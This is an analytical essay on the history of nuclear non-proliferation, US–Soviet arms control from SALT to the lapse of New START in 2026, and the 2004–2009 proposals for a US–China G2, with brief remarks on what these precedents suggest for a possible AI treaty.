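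Sweden did better with Article VIII. The co-chairmen had offered a single review conference after five years, and the final text lets a majority of parties call for another every five years. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it, though any nuclear power in the treaty can block one. The regular conferences were useful to small states, which could at least use them to make the great powers answer in public.

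Article X addressed the Italian and German objection that the 1967 draft had no time limit. It required the parties to meet after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. It also lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of its country. The superpowers had included this right of exit in their own drafts, following the test ban.

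These terms slowly won over the main industrial states that had doubted the treaty. West Germany signed only after Willy Brandt replaced Kiesinger as chancellor in 1969. West Germany and Italy ratified on the same day in 1975, once Euratom had its inspection agreement. Japan waited to ratify until it was assured of similar treatment.

| State | Signed | Became a party |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 1969 | May 1975 |
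| West Germany | November 1969 | May 1975 |
| Japan | February 1970 | June 1976 |
| South Africa | Did not sign | July 1991 |
| China | Did not sign | March 1992 |
| France | Did not sign | August 1992 |
| Brazil | Did not sign | September 1998 |
| India, Israel, Pakistan | Did not sign | Never |

### Collusion and the states it could not stop

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), combines two familiar explanations of the non-proliferation treaty. One is that the treaty is a cartel, in which the nuclear powers protect their monopoly by coercing everyone else. The other is that it is a grand bargain, in which most states willingly give up the bomb in return for civilian technology, a promise of disarmament and similar restraint by their neighbours. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a bargain alone would not stop a determined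 state from getting the bomb, and coercing every state would be too burdensome. The superpowers could collude against a few states because most of the others complied voluntarily.

Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' collusion to the trouble that early proliferation caused inside their alliances. Britain, France and China had shown both superpowers that an ally with nuclear weapons is harder to lead. Each therefore had its own reason to restrain its clients, and could do so more easily if the other did the same. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in the negotiations and in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the treaty or broke its rules. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, an effect earlier studies had doubted.

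West Germany fits well, and so do South Korea and Taiwan, which in the 1970s gave up plans to extract plutonium under American pressure. The Soviet Union kept control of its allies' spent reactor fuel. In 1977 it told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and Western governments then pressed South Africa to stop. South Africa still built six bombs, but dismantled them before joining the treaty.

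India is the easiest of the three permanent holdouts to explain because it was nobody's client. It bought Soviet arms and accepted American food but took orders from neither country. Some American officials had once been ready to encourage an Indian bomb. In 1961 a State Department planner proposed helping India to test before China did, but Rusk refused to start down "a jungle path from which I see no exit". India tested in 1974, and neither superpower punished it much. Controlling nuclear materials was easier than coercing India, and the next year the superpowers met with five other suppliers, including France, to agree on restrictions on nuclear exports.

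Israel is harder for the theory to explain, since it depended increasingly on American support. Kennedy warned its government in 1963 that this support would suffer unless Americans could inspect its reactor at Dimona. The inspectors found no proof of a weapons programme. By most accounts, President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding in 1969 that Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon and Washington would stop pressing it to sign the non-proliferation treaty. The United States could have put more pressure on Israel but was unwilling to, partly because Israel had friends in Congress.

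Pakistan shows that a superpower may ease pressure on a client's nuclear program when it needs the client's help elsewhere. The United States cut off most aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's uranium enrichment. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and in 1981 Congress waived the penalties because Washington wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviets. China, still outside the treaty, reportedly supplied a bomb design. American sanctions returned in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, and Pakistan tested in 1998.

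So Coe and Vaynman's account describes where the two powers pushed better than it predicts where they would succeed. They succeeded mostly with states that they protected and that had no pressing need for their own bomb. Some of those states might have abstained anyway, so the size of the treaty's effect is uncertain. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries could have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the record impressive, and the superpowers' pressure very likely contributed to it.

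### Why the treaty lasted

It helped that the superpowers, unlike the usual partners in a restraint agreement, could keep their own arsenals while asking other states to forgo nuclear weapons. Neither government therefore had much to justify to its generals. The US Senate, where several later arms treaties failed, approved the non-proliferation treaty by 83 votes to 15.

A holdout could also do them only limited harm. India with a handful of bombs could frighten Pakistan but, unlike the outsiders in the invented example, could not overtake a country with thousands. Robert Johnson had argued much the same about China. Proposals to copy the treaty for AI face a problem if a latecomer with good enough software could close the gap.

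Most other states wanted the rule against new nuclear powers for their own reasons. Sweden and Mexico gained nothing from having nuclear-armed neighbours, and West Germany and Japan had American protection. Bomb material was scarce and hard to make, so its suppliers could constrain even states outside the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union were also careful to negotiate in a committee with other members, put the result to a vote of the UN General Assembly, and never call it joint leadership.

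The superpowers continued to protect the treaty even when relations between them were bad. According to Chatham House, they put their differences aside at the 1985 review conference, when their arsenals were close to their peak, and helped it reach consensus.

### After the 2026 review conference

The non-proliferation treaty now has 191 parties. Their eleventh review conference ended on 22 May 2026, after four weeks in New York, without an agreed document. The previous two had also ended without one, and according to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, three in a row had never done so before.

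Iran was the main obstacle. The United States and Israel had attacked the country in February, for the second time in under a year. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president did not put the text to a decision. The United States then tried to save the section on improving future reviews as a separate measure, which Russia and China opposed.

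The nuclear powers got along much better when it came to their own obligations. The five that the treaty recognises arrived divided over Iran, Ukraine and one another's arsenals, but they still worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deletions, including references to the urgency of disarmament and to a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which had expired in February. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that it was wrong for these states to expect others to keep their side of the treaty without progress on Article VI.

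Other states could still block some proposals. The United States wanted to remove language supporting the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but a large majority kept it in. Six states that have long campaigned for disarmament, including Mexico, still complained that the nuclear powers had been less flexible than everyone else. Mexico had made a similar complaint in 1967.

The old collusion has therefore partly survived. The nuclear powers still agree on keeping their own weapons, but they no longer reliably agree on whom to stop from getting them, which was the part other countries found useful. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found in November that the divisions over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy remained.

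The treaty's next test may come before the next conference, due in 2031. Iranian legislators debated leaving the treaty in mid-November, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported. Ten days later the head of the parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026), a Russian report based on the Iranian news agency of that name. Under Article X, Iran would then have to give three months' notice. North Korea, the only state that has announced its withdrawal, did so in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

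## Superpower arms control and its opponents, 1972–2026

The non-proliferation treaty put most of its burden on other states. In the 1970s Washington and Moscow also began to limit their own nuclear forces and write rules for their own conduct. France and China objected to these agreements, even though the agreements required almost nothing of other countries. Many American senators also opposed them and had more power to act on their objections.

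### The treaty Moscow wanted

When President Nixon visited Moscow in May 1972, the two governments signed SALT I, the first agreement from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Soviet officials also proposed that the two countries renounce the use of nuclear weapons. Their September draft appears in the notes to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record of a lunch between Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. Under the draft, the two countries would promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other (Article I) and to keep the actions of third states from drawing them into a nuclear collision (Article II).

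NATO expected Soviet armies to outnumber its own, so it relied on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first. Washington therefore asked whether the treaty would still allow first use if the Soviet Union attacked an ally with conventional weapons. Moscow replied, in the Office of the Historian's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, that it would, provided that both powers tried to "localize" the use of nuclear weapons and did nothing to make their own countries targets. Under that rule, the two armies could fight a nuclear war across Germany without striking Soviet or American cities. Moscow added that the treaty would make such a war practically impossible. The treaty would not allow the two powers to use nuclear weapons against each other over the Middle East, or if either sent troops into India.

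Kissinger told the British about the proposal but hid it from the US government outside the White House. Thomas Brimelow, a senior Foreign Office official who knew the Soviet Union well, went to Washington on 10 August 1972. According to his record, published by the National Security Archive (2021), the White House disliked the Soviet idea but did not want to rebuff Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Kissinger said that, with an election coming, the administration wanted to look neither hawkish nor dovish. He also said it could act firmly when necessary only if people saw that it was ready for détente, the relaxation of tension with Moscow.

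Kissinger disliked both drafts his staff had prepared, so Brimelow and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Kissinger aide, wrote a third that afternoon. In it, the British side emphasized America's existing obligations to its allies and under the UN Charter. Brimelow thought that any text Moscow could accept would weaken confidence in American protection, and that it would be better to drop the matter. He doubted that the White House would do so, and advised London to make the next message to Brezhnev "as harmless as possible".

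The British also had business with Kissinger about their own nuclear missiles, and on the same trip Patrick Nairne, another British official, collected four American options for modernising them. The British code-named their work on the Soviet proposal "Hullabaloo" and did not tell Kissinger. He had asked them to keep the Soviet drafts and the American minutes in the Cabinet Secretary's office. The Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, sent Brimelow's record to two ministers anyway, noting that this was a formal breach of Kissinger's conditions.

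By October the American draft had replaced the promise with an aim to work towards binding obligations, which would depend on both sides giving up the threat or use of force altogether. Gromyko complained that this was only a goal and that nothing remained of the Soviet Article I. Kissinger replied that the allies relied more than the United States did on the idea of using nuclear weapons in their own defence.

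The British also proposed a joint American–Soviet group to study and consult on the problem, the article that most resembled a condominium. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973) records that Kissinger asked British officials on 19 April, "What else would a condominium do?" and wondered how Peking would read it. Brimelow admitted that the British had never really believed in the clause and had proposed it so that the two powers could talk without ever reaching a conclusion. Moscow disliked it as well, and the clause was dropped.

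### What Article IV said

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. Its text (United Nations, *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war*, 1974) makes removing the danger of nuclear war an "objective" of both countries' policies. Each is to refrain from threatening or using force against the other, the other's allies or other countries "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security".

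Article IV contains the main new duty. If there is a risk of nuclear conflict between the two powers, or between either of them and another country, the two "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert it. The same duty applies if relations between other countries seem likely to bring about a nuclear war involving either power. Article V allows each power to inform its allies and the UN about the consultations but does not require it to. Article VI preserves existing alliances and the right of self-defence.

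Article IV is a borderline case if the test is whether a deal sets terms that others have to live with. It gave no orders to third states, but if Egypt and Israel went to war, it required Washington and Moscow to discuss the war privately and at once, and neither Egypt nor Israel had a right to take part.

Kissinger (1973), in *News Conference by Henry Kissinger (22 June 1973)*, told reporters that Article VI of the agreement fully covered NATO and that the agreement put no particular restraint on how either side would fight if war came. One reporter said the phrase about endangering peace left a hole large enough for a truck to go through. Kissinger answered that the agreement would mean nothing if the signatories behaved like "sharp lawyers". He also said it did not need to be a treaty, because it required no particular positive action from the United States. It therefore did not go to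 the Senate for a vote.

### France, China and the fear of a deal

Kissinger told the same reporters that his government had closely consulted several NATO allies. In April, though, he had planned to tell the French only once he had a date for a visit by Michel Jobert, their new foreign minister, and to tell the NATO Council shortly before Brezhnev arrived. At the end of May, about three weeks before the signing, Nixon warned the French president, Georges Pompidou, that the Soviets wanted a condominium with the United States and had China in mind as well as Europe, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

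The June agreement was first tested in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Kissinger flew to Moscow and worked out a ceasefire with Brezhnev, which the Security Council adopted within hours. When fighting continued, Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together, and warned that he might otherwise act alone. The United States refused, raised the alert level of its forces around the world, and told Brezhnev that a unilateral move would break the agreement. Most of the European allies learned of the alert afterwards, though it included American forces on their soil.

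Jobert told the French National Assembly on 12 November that an "effective condominium" had left the rest of the world powerless, and that Europe had been humiliated and treated as a "non-person". *Telegram 30644 From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, published by the Office of the Historian, reports that he concluded France should go on building Europe. He was right that Europe had been excluded, but the crisis was poor evidence of joint rule. Washington had just rejected the one joint operation on offer because it wanted to keep Soviet troops out of the Middle East.

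Political scientists call the fear behind such complaints abandonment. An ally that depends on a stronger power worries that its protector will stand aside in a war, or secure its own safety through a deal at the ally's expense. The opposite fear, entrapment, is that the protector will drag the ally into a quarrel it doesn't want. Steps that ease one fear tend to worsen the other. In a July 1977 memorandum, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, complained that the Europeans feared a condominium when relations between Washington and Moscow improved, and feared for their security when relations worsened. *Nervous Allies*, a German dissertation, takes its title from the memorandum.

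The complaint was fair, but the allies' fear was reasonable, because the Soviet message of September 1972 had described a war confined to their territory. The British, who had seen the Soviet drafts, worked for months to remove the basis for such a war. The allies gained some reassurance in June 1974, when NATO's members signed a declaration in which the United States reaffirmed its commitment to defend its allies and all promised timely consultation. The declaration also recognised that the British and French nuclear forces deterred attack in their own right, as French governments had long maintained.

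China had no alliance to invoke, but Kissinger had been courting it since 1971 and did not want to lose it. A note of 13 September 1972 rules out any wording that implied "a condominium by our two countries". The history office titles it *Note From the Government of the Soviet Union* (1972), but it is more likely American, because it opens with what "the President" had considered and is in a White House file of exchanges with China. When Trend argued that the agreement's first article protected the Chinese, Kissinger said he did not know whether they wanted protection.

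In August 1973 Premier Zhou Enlai told the Chinese Communist Party's congress that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded as well as contended, and that the collusion was temporary. Deng Xiaoping, then a vice-premier, took this argument to the UN General Assembly on 10 April 1974. He placed the two superpowers in the first world, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America in the third, and the developed countries in between in the second. He called the superpowers the biggest exploiters of the time and the source of a new world war. He dismissed their talk of limiting strategic arms as "empty talk" and any agreements they reached as a façade. He promised that China would never seek to be a superpower, and said that if it ever became one, the world's people should help the Chinese people overthrow it.

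Deng also urged other exporters of raw materials to copy the Arab oil producers, who had just cut supplies to punish Israel's supporters. He had noticed that outsiders could use a chokepoint against the first world without matching its weapons.

Moscow still liked the idea of a pact between the two most important powers. Brezhnev later offered Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, an agreement that he said would eliminate nuclear war for many years. Ford suggested that they first get the "laggards" to sign the non-proliferation treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

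### The second negotiation

American legislators could stop the two powers, whereas France and China could only embarrass them. The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) gives the standard account of this problem, describing international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government at one level and, at the other, with the people at home who must approve the result, whether by a formal vote or by going along with it. Putnam calls all the deals those people would approve a "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

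A simple example shows how little room for agreement there may be. Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union are dividing 100 missiles, and Soviet leaders will accept any split that gives them at least 45. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 attend, the outcome depends on the 34th most hostile senator, because the treaty fails without that vote. If this senator wants at least 50 missiles for the United States, any American share from 50 to 55 would satisfy both sides. If the senator wants at least 60, no treaty the Soviets would accept can pass, however well the two leaders get along.

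Putnam added that a leader with a small win-set can extract better terms by telling the other side that the legislature will accept nothing less. But the other side then has reason to fear what he called involuntary defection, in which a leader signs in good faith but cannot get the agreement ratified. Leaders can enlarge a win-set by winning votes with side payments or by choosing a form of agreement that needs fewer votes. The Soviet leadership also had to satisfy its generals and party chiefs, but it did so in private, so American domestic bargaining is much easier to follow.

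### Senator Jackson's amendments

SALT I had two parts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years and needed only a majority in each house of Congress. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054. The administration defended this gap by arguing that the United States had more bombers and warheads.

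Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The White House endorsed the amendment after Jackson removed a clause that would have let the United States abandon the agreement if Soviet action threatened its deterrent. Kissinger assured Gromyko that the amendment was only advisory. Asked why Jackson had proposed it, Kissinger said that Jackson wanted to run for president in 1976 and was also committed to parts of the missile-defence programme.

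Kissinger was formally right, but later negotiators could not ignore what the Senate had voted for. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a new treaty that gave each side the same ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers. Jackson then complained that the ceiling was too high.

His second amendment did more harm to détente. In October 1972 the two governments signed a trade agreement under which the Soviet Union would get normal American tariffs and pay $722 million towards its wartime debts. That summer Moscow had imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, many of them Jews who wanted to go to Israel. Jackson and Charles Vanik, a congressman from Ohio, proposed denying normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. The House passed the measure by 319 votes to 80 and the Senate by 88 to 0.

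Kissinger tried to satisfy both governments' domestic needs. Moscow quietly let more people leave and stopped collecting the tax. In October 1974 Kissinger exchanged letters with Jackson about what to expect. Jackson then told reporters that 60,000 emigrants a year would be a suitable benchmark, and Gromyko denied having promised any figure. Soviet leaders could perhaps tolerate more emigration, but not an American senator announcing it as a concession. Ford signed the law on 3 January 1975, and Moscow rejected the trade terms within days. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

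The amendment may have strengthened Kissinger's hand while it was still a threat. Once it became law he had nothing left to trade.

### Buying votes for SALT II and New START

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. To win over doubtful senators, Carter had approved a large new missile, the MX, shortly before the signing, and in December he promised to raise defence spending by about 5% a year above inflation. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty by only 9 votes to 6. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to put off its debate, and it never voted on the treaty. Historians disagree about whether the treaty would have passed without the invasion, since opponents were close to the 34 votes they needed to block it. Both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986, so the failure mattered less than it might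 have.

President Obama offered the Senate more and won approval for New START, which he and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed in April 2010. Jon Kyl, who led the bargaining for Senate Republicans, wanted money to modernise nuclear weapons and the plants that maintain them. The administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and plants, on top of more than $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. Obama also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit American missile defences in Europe.

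The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. Thirteen Republicans voted for it. The side payment, more money for nuclear modernization, had won over some of Jon Kyl's Republican colleagues, but he voted against the treaty. Much of the money went to new weapons that would outlast the treaty's limits. Any AI agreement that took the form of a treaty would need the same two-thirds majority.

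### China's empty chair

| Agreement | Signed | Main limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Freeze on missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 missiles and bombers, then 2,250 | Never came into force |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
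| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads | Expired in 2026 |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Japan helped make the ban worldwide by objecting to an earlier version that would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia. It argued that this version would make Europe safer by leaving Japan at risk.

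China was not a party to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, so it was free to build the land-based missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union had given up. In 2007 Washington and Moscow invited all countries to join the ban, without success. Ten years later Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told senators that about 95% of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. Meanwhile the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia said had a legal range.

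When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he cited both Russia and China as reasons. The two are hard to separate. Russia's missile gave Washington legal grounds to withdraw and persuaded NATO's members to support the decision. China gave Washington a military reason to prefer leaving the treaty to repairing it, since American planners wanted medium-range missiles in Asia whatever Russia did. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later the Pentagon tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned.

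New START was a harder case for China, because nobody could accuse China of exceeding the limits. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China had about 240 warheads when Obama signed the treaty and at least 600 by 2025, when Russia had about 4,300 in its military stockpile and the United States about 3,700. In June 2020 the Trump administration invited China to arms talks with Russia in Vienna, and the American envoy posted a photograph of Chinese flags in front of empty seats. The next month a Chinese official, Fu Cong, said China would be happy to take part if the United States came down to its level.

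Equality, the principle that Jackson had made the price of any treaty, does not stretch to three. Suppose that Washington insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, because it might have to deter both at once, and that Moscow insists on as many as Washington. Write *U*, *R* and *C* for the three arsenals. The demands are

*U* ≥ *R* + *C* and *R* ≥ *U*

which together require *C* to be zero. Any Chinese arsenal at all rules out a deal. Many American specialists deny that the United States needs to match the other two combined, and without that demand a deal becomes possible. But the demand has supporters in Washington, and each new Chinese missile silo gives them a better argument.

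President Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START in 2021 for the five years the treaty allowed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said Russia would keep to the limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump first said this sounded like a good idea, but on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty ended, he rejected an extension and called for a new, modernised treaty. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said that real arms control was impossible without China. Beijing again declined to join, citing the difference in size between the arsenals.

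No treaty has replaced New START. Russia said in February that it would not exceed the old limits as long as the United States did not, but this unilateral statement provides for no inspections. The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised at Shenzhen would at least include China, but it sets no limits on weapons.

Some older arrangements remained in force after the treaty lapsed, including a 1988 agreement to give notice of ballistic missile launches. The 1973 agreement also has unlimited duration, under Article VII, and sets no numerical limits.

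## What the G2 proposals asked of the United States and China, 2004–2009

Washington and Moscow signed arms control treaties without China, but China was harder to leave out of economic negotiations. By the mid-2000s it was selling Americans far more than it bought from them and lending much of the money back. C. Fred Bergsten, a former US Treasury official who directed the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, proposed that the two countries settle this and other economic problems between themselves before taking them to larger groups. He called the pair the G2, and other writers soon used the name for their own plans.

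### The money behind the idea

In 2008 the United States bought about $338 billion of goods from China and sold it about $70 billion. The $268 billion gap was a third of the total US goods deficit. A surplus like China's tends to push up the seller's currency, because exporters exchange the dollars they earn for their own money. China's central bank prevented this by buying the dollars with newly created renminbi. Bergsten (2012), in *Assessing the Strategic and Economic Dialogue*, put the purchases at one to two billion dollars a day for at least five years.

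The central bank put much of this money into US government debt, which helped keep American interest rates low and let Americans go on borrowing and buying. In September 2008 China passed Japan as the largest foreign holder of that debt. Kissinger, in *Forging a New Agenda with China* (RealClearWorld, August 2009), put those holdings at nearly $1 trillion. Scissors (2009), in *A U.S.-China G-2*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, thought China's total dollar assets might exceed $1.5 trillion.

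These holdings gave each country some power over the other. The Congressional Research Service's *China and the Global Financial Crisis* (2009) warned that China could affect the US economy if it stopped buying American debt. But China would also suffer if the dollar fell. If the renminbi rose by 20%, $1.5 trillion of dollar assets would lose a sixth of their value in renminbi, or about $250 billion. Bergsten doubted that such losses would change Chinese policy. He told a 2005 meeting, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America and the World Economy*, that Asian governments regarded their dollar purchases as an export subsidy and would never write down the losses.

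The historian Niall Ferguson and the economist Moritz Schularick named this relationship "Chimerica" in 2007. China got export jobs, and Americans got cheap goods and cheap credit. The word described an economic dependence and did not propose joint rule, although Agence France-Presse's *G2 appeals to some but Beijing unlikely to back it* (2009) treated the two ideas as one. Later in 2009, Ferguson and Schularick argued in *The End of Chimerica* that the arrangement could not last and that China should let its currency rise, as West Germany and Japan had done after their own export booms.

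### From stakeholder to partner

In September 2005 Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international system that had helped it grow rich. He wanted Chinese help with North Korea and Iran, better protection of intellectual property and a more flexible currency. Brookings' *The United States and China* (2011) explains the phrase as offering China a role in world leadership in return, provided that it helped to defend the system. Zoellick was inviting China to join an order that others had designed, so his proposal falls well short of a G2.

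In a lecture transcribed in Brookings' *Still in Command* (2009), the French economist Jean Pisani-Ferry recalled that Bergsten's first proposed G2, in 2003, paired the United States with the European Union. Two years later Bergsten wanted the United States to form separate G2s with the EU, China, Japan and Saudi Arabia. By 2009 he wanted only the one with China, because he thought the EU could not speak with one voice. Bergsten himself dated his US–China proposal to 2004, and it appeared in his 2005 book *The United States and the World Economy*.

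Europe and Japan would each have had a private channel to Washington under the earlier idea of several G2s, whereas a single US–China G2 would have left them waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree. Bergsten chose China because it led the emerging economies and had the largest surplus, while the United States led the rich economies and had the largest deficit. Size alone did not justify the choice, since in 2008 the EU's economy was larger than America's, and Japan's was still larger than China's at market exchange rates.

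At the 2005 meeting Bergsten focused mostly on China's currency. China had spent $200 billion in the previous year to hold the renminbi down, and other Asian governments held their currencies down too, to avoid losing sales to China. The dollar had therefore fallen mainly against the euro and other floating currencies. Bergsten wanted China to stop intervening and the United States to save more. He also suggested threatening a tariff on all Chinese goods. He reasoned that if the renminbi was undervalued by 25%, the tariff would have to be 50%, because a tariff raises the price of imports but does not help American exports.

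Bergsten's best-known version of the proposal, "A Partnership of Equals", appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2008. It offered China more but was just as critical of it. China Economics Blog's *BERGSTEN on China's trade challenge* (2008) reprinted several of the complaints. Bergsten wrote that China had refused to open its markets further in the Doha Round, the world trade talks that began in 2001. He also said that it preferred regional agreements that served politics more than trade, and that it led the opposition to an American plan for a Pacific free-trade area. He admitted that American and European protection of farmers had also damaged the Doha talks.

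Bergsten proposed to improve China's behaviour by sharing leadership with it. Passages quoted in a hostile essay from the Rising Powers Initiative call for a "true partnership with Beijing" to lead the world economy jointly, with China as America's main partner. China would gain status and a say in the rules before other countries saw them, but would have to take on the duties that Bergsten accused it of avoiding. The United States would give up some of its freedom to decide alone and gain a partner whose consent it needed anyway. *Thinking About Asia* (2010) noted that policy circles mostly remembered the simpler argument that the two largest economies should lead. According to Arora's *Leading the Way* (2022), Bergsten later made shared leadership explicitly conditional, calling for "conditional competitive collaboration", in which the two countries lead together as long as each keeps its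 obligations.

### The versions of 2009

Zbigniew Brzezinski, who as Carter's adviser had complained that Europeans feared a condominium, proposed something closer to one in January 2009. He was in Beijing for the thirtieth anniversary of the diplomatic relations he had helped to negotiate. His published speech, *Moving toward a reconciliation of civilizations* (Brzezinski, 2009), called for an "informal G2" and regular private meetings between the two countries' leaders about the world in general.

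Brzezinski wanted China to join the talks with Iran directly, consult with Washington on mediating between India and Pakistan, and help settle the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. He also wanted the two countries to work on climate change, a standby UN peacekeeping force and the worldwide abolition of nuclear weapons. They would expand the G8, the group of rich democracies and Russia, to 14 or 16 members. He said the partnership would run parallel to America's ties with Europe and Japan.

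Much of this list consisted of problems the United States already had and wanted help with. China would gain prestige and access to the president, but the speech offered little on the matters China cared about most. The speech mentioned Taiwan only as the obstacle that had held up negotiations in 1977.

Two months later Zoellick, by then president of the World Bank, and Justin Yifu Lin, its Chinese chief economist, published the narrowest version of the G2 proposal. The global financial crisis had become a severe recession, and the G20, a group of large rich and emerging economies, was about to meet in London. In *Recovery rides on The 'G-2'*, Zoellick and Lin (2009) wrote, "Without a strong G-2, the G-20 will disappoint." They asked both governments to keep spending, resist protectionism and help the vulnerable in poor countries.

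Unlike Bergsten, Zoellick and Lin did not consider a higher renminbi the main long-term remedy. China saved as much as half of its output. Household savings were about 20% of output, much as in India, and an unusually large share of the rest came from big companies. Four large banks lent mainly to those companies, while the small and medium-sized firms that employed 80% of workers could hardly borrow. Zoellick and Lin therefore wanted China to build up local banks, raise wages and social protection, and open industries such as telecommunications to competition. They also wanted the United States to save more and control its budget deficit. In return, each country could expect steadier growth in the other, since China depended on American customers and Washington on Chinese lenders.

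The first meeting of a new US–China dialogue in July 2009 adopted some of this agenda. In the U.S. Treasury's *The First U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Economic Track Joint Fact Sheet*, the United States promised to raise national saving as a share of output but set no numerical target.

### What two countries could deliver

The stimulus packages were the clearest case of the two countries providing a benefit to others. China announced a package of about $586 billion in November 2008, and President Obama signed one of $787 billion in February 2009. The packages equaled roughly 13% of a year's output in China and 5.5% in the United States, with the spending spread over two years or more. Other countries gained from the extra demand without having to agree to anything.

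But the two countries adopted their packages without an agreement between them. China announced its own more than two months before Obama took office, and Congress passed the American one to save American jobs. In the invented example, neither power would pay for a stimulus alone, but in this crisis each decided that the spending was worthwhile whatever the other did. Other countries also made large contributions. Pisani-Ferry cited International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that in 2009 the G20 countries outside the G7 spent more than the G7 relative to the size of their economies.

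Many of the other requests depended on restraint, and outsiders could weaken most of them.

| Request | Kind | What other states could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus spending | Provision | Benefit without contributing |
| More Chinese consumption | Provision | Sell more to China |
| Stop holding down the renminbi | Restraint | Hold down their own currencies and take China's customers |
| No new trade barriers | Restraint | Raise their own |
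| Lower emissions | Restraint | Keep emitting; they produced about 60% of the world's carbon dioxide |
| Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Restraint | Build a weapon, or help another state to |

The currency request was the most promising of the requests for restraint. Bergsten had argued that other Asian governments were holding down their currencies largely because China did, so they might let them rise if China did the same. The request on the Doha Round was the least promising. A deal between Washington and Beijing might have revived the talks, but concluding them required the consent of all 153 members of the World Trade Organization.

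American saving is hard to classify because if Americans borrowed and bought less, the world would have a safer financial system but less demand for its goods. Others would then have to spend more, which is why Zoellick and Lin wanted the change to happen gradually.

### Bergsten and his critics

In "The G-2 Mirage" (*Foreign Affairs*, spring 2009), a response to the proposals, Elizabeth Economy and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the two governments cooperated badly because their interests, values and capabilities did not match, and that more attention from leaders would not help. They predicted that closer formal ties would raise hopes for a partnership "that cannot be met" (quoted in Carafano 2014, *Why a U.S.-China "G2" Won't Work*). They advised Washington to coordinate its China policy with Japan, the EU and other allies first.

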